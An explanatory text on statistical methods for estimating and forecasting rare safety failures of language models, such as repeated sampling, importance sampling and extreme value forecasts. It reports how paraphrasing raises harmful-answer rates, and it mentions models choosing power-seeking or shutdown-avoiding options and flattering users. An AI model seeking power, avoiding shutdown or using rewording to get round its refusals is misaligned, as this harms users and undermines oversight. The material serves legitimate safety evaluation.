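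Suppose the model answers all 100 requests without refusing. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3% for its refusal rate across all wordings. Because the sample is random, this limit also covers wordings that don't appear in it. But if the developer trains the model on the 63 wordings in the sample, good results on those wordings become weak evidence about the half of requests that use other wordings.

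The estimate only works for a random sample of real usage. A benchmark usually contains each wording once, so the formula would give an unseen share of 100% whatever people write. Evaluators also have to decide when two wordings count as the same. Long requests almost never repeat exactly, so the estimate will be close to 100% unless evaluators group requests that differ only in details such as spelling.

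### Rare requests and rare answers

A failure can be rare because few people use the wording that causes it. It can also be rare because the model only occasionally gives an unsafe answer to a common wording. In the notation introduced earlier, the failure rate for intent i is

Σₓ P(x|i) × q(x),

where P(x|i) is the share of people who use wording x and q(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. The two kinds of rarity can lead to the same overall rate.

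| What is rare | Share of people who use the wording | Failure probability on that wording | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| The answer | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If evaluators send the common wording 3,000 times, they have a 95% chance of seeing the rare answer, but they will never find the rare request. Testing many rewrites once each could find the rare request but would probably miss a rare answer to any particular wording.

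*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models with 100 responses per prompt and setting. Even at temperature 0, about 5.5% of responses were failures. It concludes that testing with only a few responses systematically underestimates the risk. Such testing does underestimate the share of prompts that ever fail, but even one response per prompt gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the average failure rate.

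### Ten thousand answers to the same request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured rare answers on a much larger scale. The researchers sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open models without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one response by always choosing the most probable next token, then 10,000 more at temperature 1, which allows random variation. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

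| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B in the last column is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 responses, not the share of responses that were harmful. The result matters most when many people send the same request or one person keeps resending it.

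The number of responses per request also affected which model looked safer. With few responses, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after 1,000 responses it had done so for more requests than Qwen.

Judge errors add up here, as they do in a union rate. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The judge can't have made errors that often on every model, since the figure for Olmo was only 17.9%. It would still help to have people read the rare responses it flagged.

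### Importance sampling

Collecting ten thousand responses to each of 313 requests means more than three million responses per model. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer. Evaluators collect responses from a second model, the *proposal*, that fails more often than the target model. They then give less weight to failures that the proposal is more likely than the target to produce.

Let p(z|x) be the probability that the target gives response z to request x, and let r(z|x) be the same probability for the proposal. Let h(z) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k responses z₁ to z_k from the proposal, the estimated failure probability is

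q(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(zⱼ|x) / r(zⱼ|x)] × h(zⱼ).

Suppose the failure is a refusal to answer the shirt question, always in the same words. The target refuses once in 10,000 responses and the proposal refuses once in five. Among 500 responses from the proposal, about 100 are refusals. The proposal is 2,000 times as likely to refuse, so each refusal counts as 1/2,000. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the target's actual refusal rate. With 500 responses from the target, there is a 95% chance of seeing no refusals.

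In the study, the researchers created the proposal by altering the target's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering the user and making up facts, which can happen even with harmless requests, though the researchers tested only 20 requests for each.

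The proposal must be able to produce every harmful response that the target can produce. If it almost never produces some of them, most estimates will be too low, and a few will be far too high because a single response gets a very large weight.

The smallest estimates are also impossible to check directly. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure probability at five in a trillion. Ten thousand direct responses without a failure would show only that the true figure is probably below 0.03%. The comparison with direct sampling included only requests for which direct sampling had found a harmful response, so it doesn't validate the method at such low probabilities.

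Importance sampling in this form requires access to the target model's internal parameters, which for a commercial model usually only the developer has.

### Finding rare answers without measuring their rate

Sometimes evaluators want examples of rare failures to study or train against, and don't need to know how common they are. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* calls this *exploration*, as opposed to *estimation*.

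*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, March 2026) introduced a method that keeps the request fixed and looks for responses that differ in meaning. The method found failures for about as many requests as large-scale random sampling, with 8% to 29% of the computation.

A model trained on unsafe responses found this way failed on 24% of requests, compared with 36% when the examples came from random sampling. The method is designed to favour unusual responses and doesn't correct for this, so the number of failures it finds can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

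Hajra and colleagues found that varying both the request and the response uncovered more kinds of failure than varying either alone. This supports testing for rare requests and rare responses together.

### How much a rewrite can change the probability

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also combines the two. The paper used Grok 3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request. Grok 3 refused to reword four requests related to biology, which left 309 requests. The paper then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each paraphrase.

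Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the estimates for one request, which concerned spreading xenophobia.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in 1,100,000 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1 in 7,700,000 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

A test that samples one response per wording would miss many changes in the probability of an unsafe answer. If rewording a prompt raises that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the test will almost certainly record a safe answer for both wordings.

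The table compares one original with the worst of 25 rewrites, which exaggerates the effect of a typical rewrite. Even if the original were no safer than the rewrites on average, the most harmful of the 26 wordings would be a rewrite 25 times out of 26. So the result shows how much the probability can vary between wordings, but not that rewording generally makes models less safe.

The direct test with 100 tries, described earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, also supported the high estimates for the other two models. When the researchers replaced each original request with the rewrite that had the highest estimate, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B.

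Some of the change may come from paraphrases that altered the intent of the request. The researchers considered the paraphrases generally equivalent to the originals, but one original asked for cleaning products to poison a neighbour's dog, while its paraphrase asked which products might poison the dog, a question a worried neighbour could also ask.

The models were also small, and none reasoned before answering. Larger models might be more consistent, but the study doesn't test this. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, so the study also doesn't show whether rare phrasings have a larger effect.

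### Forecasting the worst new request

Evaluators can use the failure probabilities of tested requests to forecast those of new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose failure probability q(x) is no higher than a threshold τ. A new request from the same source stays within the threshold with probability F(τ). If n new requests are independent, the probability that they all do is F(τ)^n, so

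P(at least one of n requests exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

Suppose 2 of 1,000 tested requests have a failure probability above 10%. Then F(10%) is 0.998, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds 10% is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or 86%.

To test the formula, the researchers pooled all 7,725 paraphrases, used a random 30% to make forecasts, and treated the other 70% as new requests. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. Each original had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every "new" request was a rewording of one already in the first group. A harder test would keep all the paraphrases of an original in the same group, so that the forecasts had to cover new intents.

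The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst request in the test. If none of the 1,000 tested requests exceeds 10%, F(10%) is 1, and the forecast is zero even for a billion new requests.

### Extrapolating beyond the test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. They first convert each failure probability into a score:

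ψ(x) = −log(−log q(x)).

A higher failure probability gives a higher score. They assume that beyond a certain point, the share of requests with a score above ψ falls exponentially, as it does in the tail of a *Gumbel distribution*. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = b − aψ.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. In n requests, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

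ψₙ = (b + log n) / a.

In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log q by the same factor, which is 2 in this invented example.

| Requests | −log₁₀ q of the riskiest request | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

The evaluator measures the first two rows and extrapolates the other two. With one response per request, the model would almost certainly get a perfect score on the first 1,000 requests, although it would give a harmful answer to the riskiest of the 100,000 requests one time in ten.

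Extreme value theory allows three kinds of tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the regular way language models' errors decrease during training. They present this analogy as motivation rather than proof, so the method's reliability has to be judged by how well it performs in tests.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main test, a language model generated up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after safety training.

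They compared the Gumbel method, which concentrates on the highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Errors are measured in powers of ten, so the table also shows them as factors.

| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 (factor of 50) | 2.4 (factor of 250) |
| Share of requests above a risk threshold | 0.8 (factor of 6) | 3.7 (factor of 5,000) |
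| Chance of at least one failure, one response per request | 1.3 (factor of 20) | 2.5 (factor of 300) |

An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but the probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

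Most of these tests measured failure as the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate without generating responses. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other ways, so these probabilities are only a proxy for the real risk.

A smaller test sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but they covered at most 10,000 requests. A response that contains the key term also isn't necessarily useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

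The method also did well on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.06, or about 15%. These probabilities were much larger and varied less, so they were easier to forecast.

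The forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many requests as the tests. A popular chatbot receives billions of requests a day, so a forecast from 1,000 requests would have to cover a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they couldn't check this because it would have meant generating millions or billions of requests. Since the line depends on only ten scores, a few unusual requests in the test could change such a forecast considerably.

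### When people change how they ask

Both forecasting methods assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only the effect of having more requests. They suggest taking test requests from past usage or a small public trial.

A model's failure rate can change when its users change their wording, even if the model stays the same. Suppose one wording of a harmful request always gets an unsafe answer, and one in a million people with that intent uses it. Ten million requests from such people would produce about ten failures from this wording. If somebody posts the wording online and one in a thousand starts using it, the same number of requests would produce about 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that changes in how people use a model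 can make rare failures much more common, whether or not anyone intends this.

Evaluators who know how likely each wording is to cause a failure can recalculate the overall failure rate for a new mix of wordings. This is importance sampling applied to requests instead of responses. The calculation weights each wording by its share of the new mix divided by its share of the test, so it can't include wordings that the test lacked.

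Extrapolation has the same weakness. If a test contains only English requests, its ten highest scores provide no information about a language in which the model's safety training failed. The forecast could be accurate for English but far too low once people use the other language.

The formula 1 − F(τ)^n treats requests as random draws, an assumption that also fails when people choose their wordings deliberately. Someone who learns from each refusal can reach a risky wording in far fewer attempts. The union rate is a more relevant measure for such a person, provided the tested wordings include the kinds they would try.

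Evaluators can use the Good–Turing estimate to detect some changes in usage. If the estimate is that 21% of next month's requests will have new wordings and 35% do, usage has probably changed, and the old forecasts need updating. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest failure probability while a model is in use and revising the forecast as requests come in. A developer could then respond before failures become common, although the first people to use a new wording would already have received their answers.
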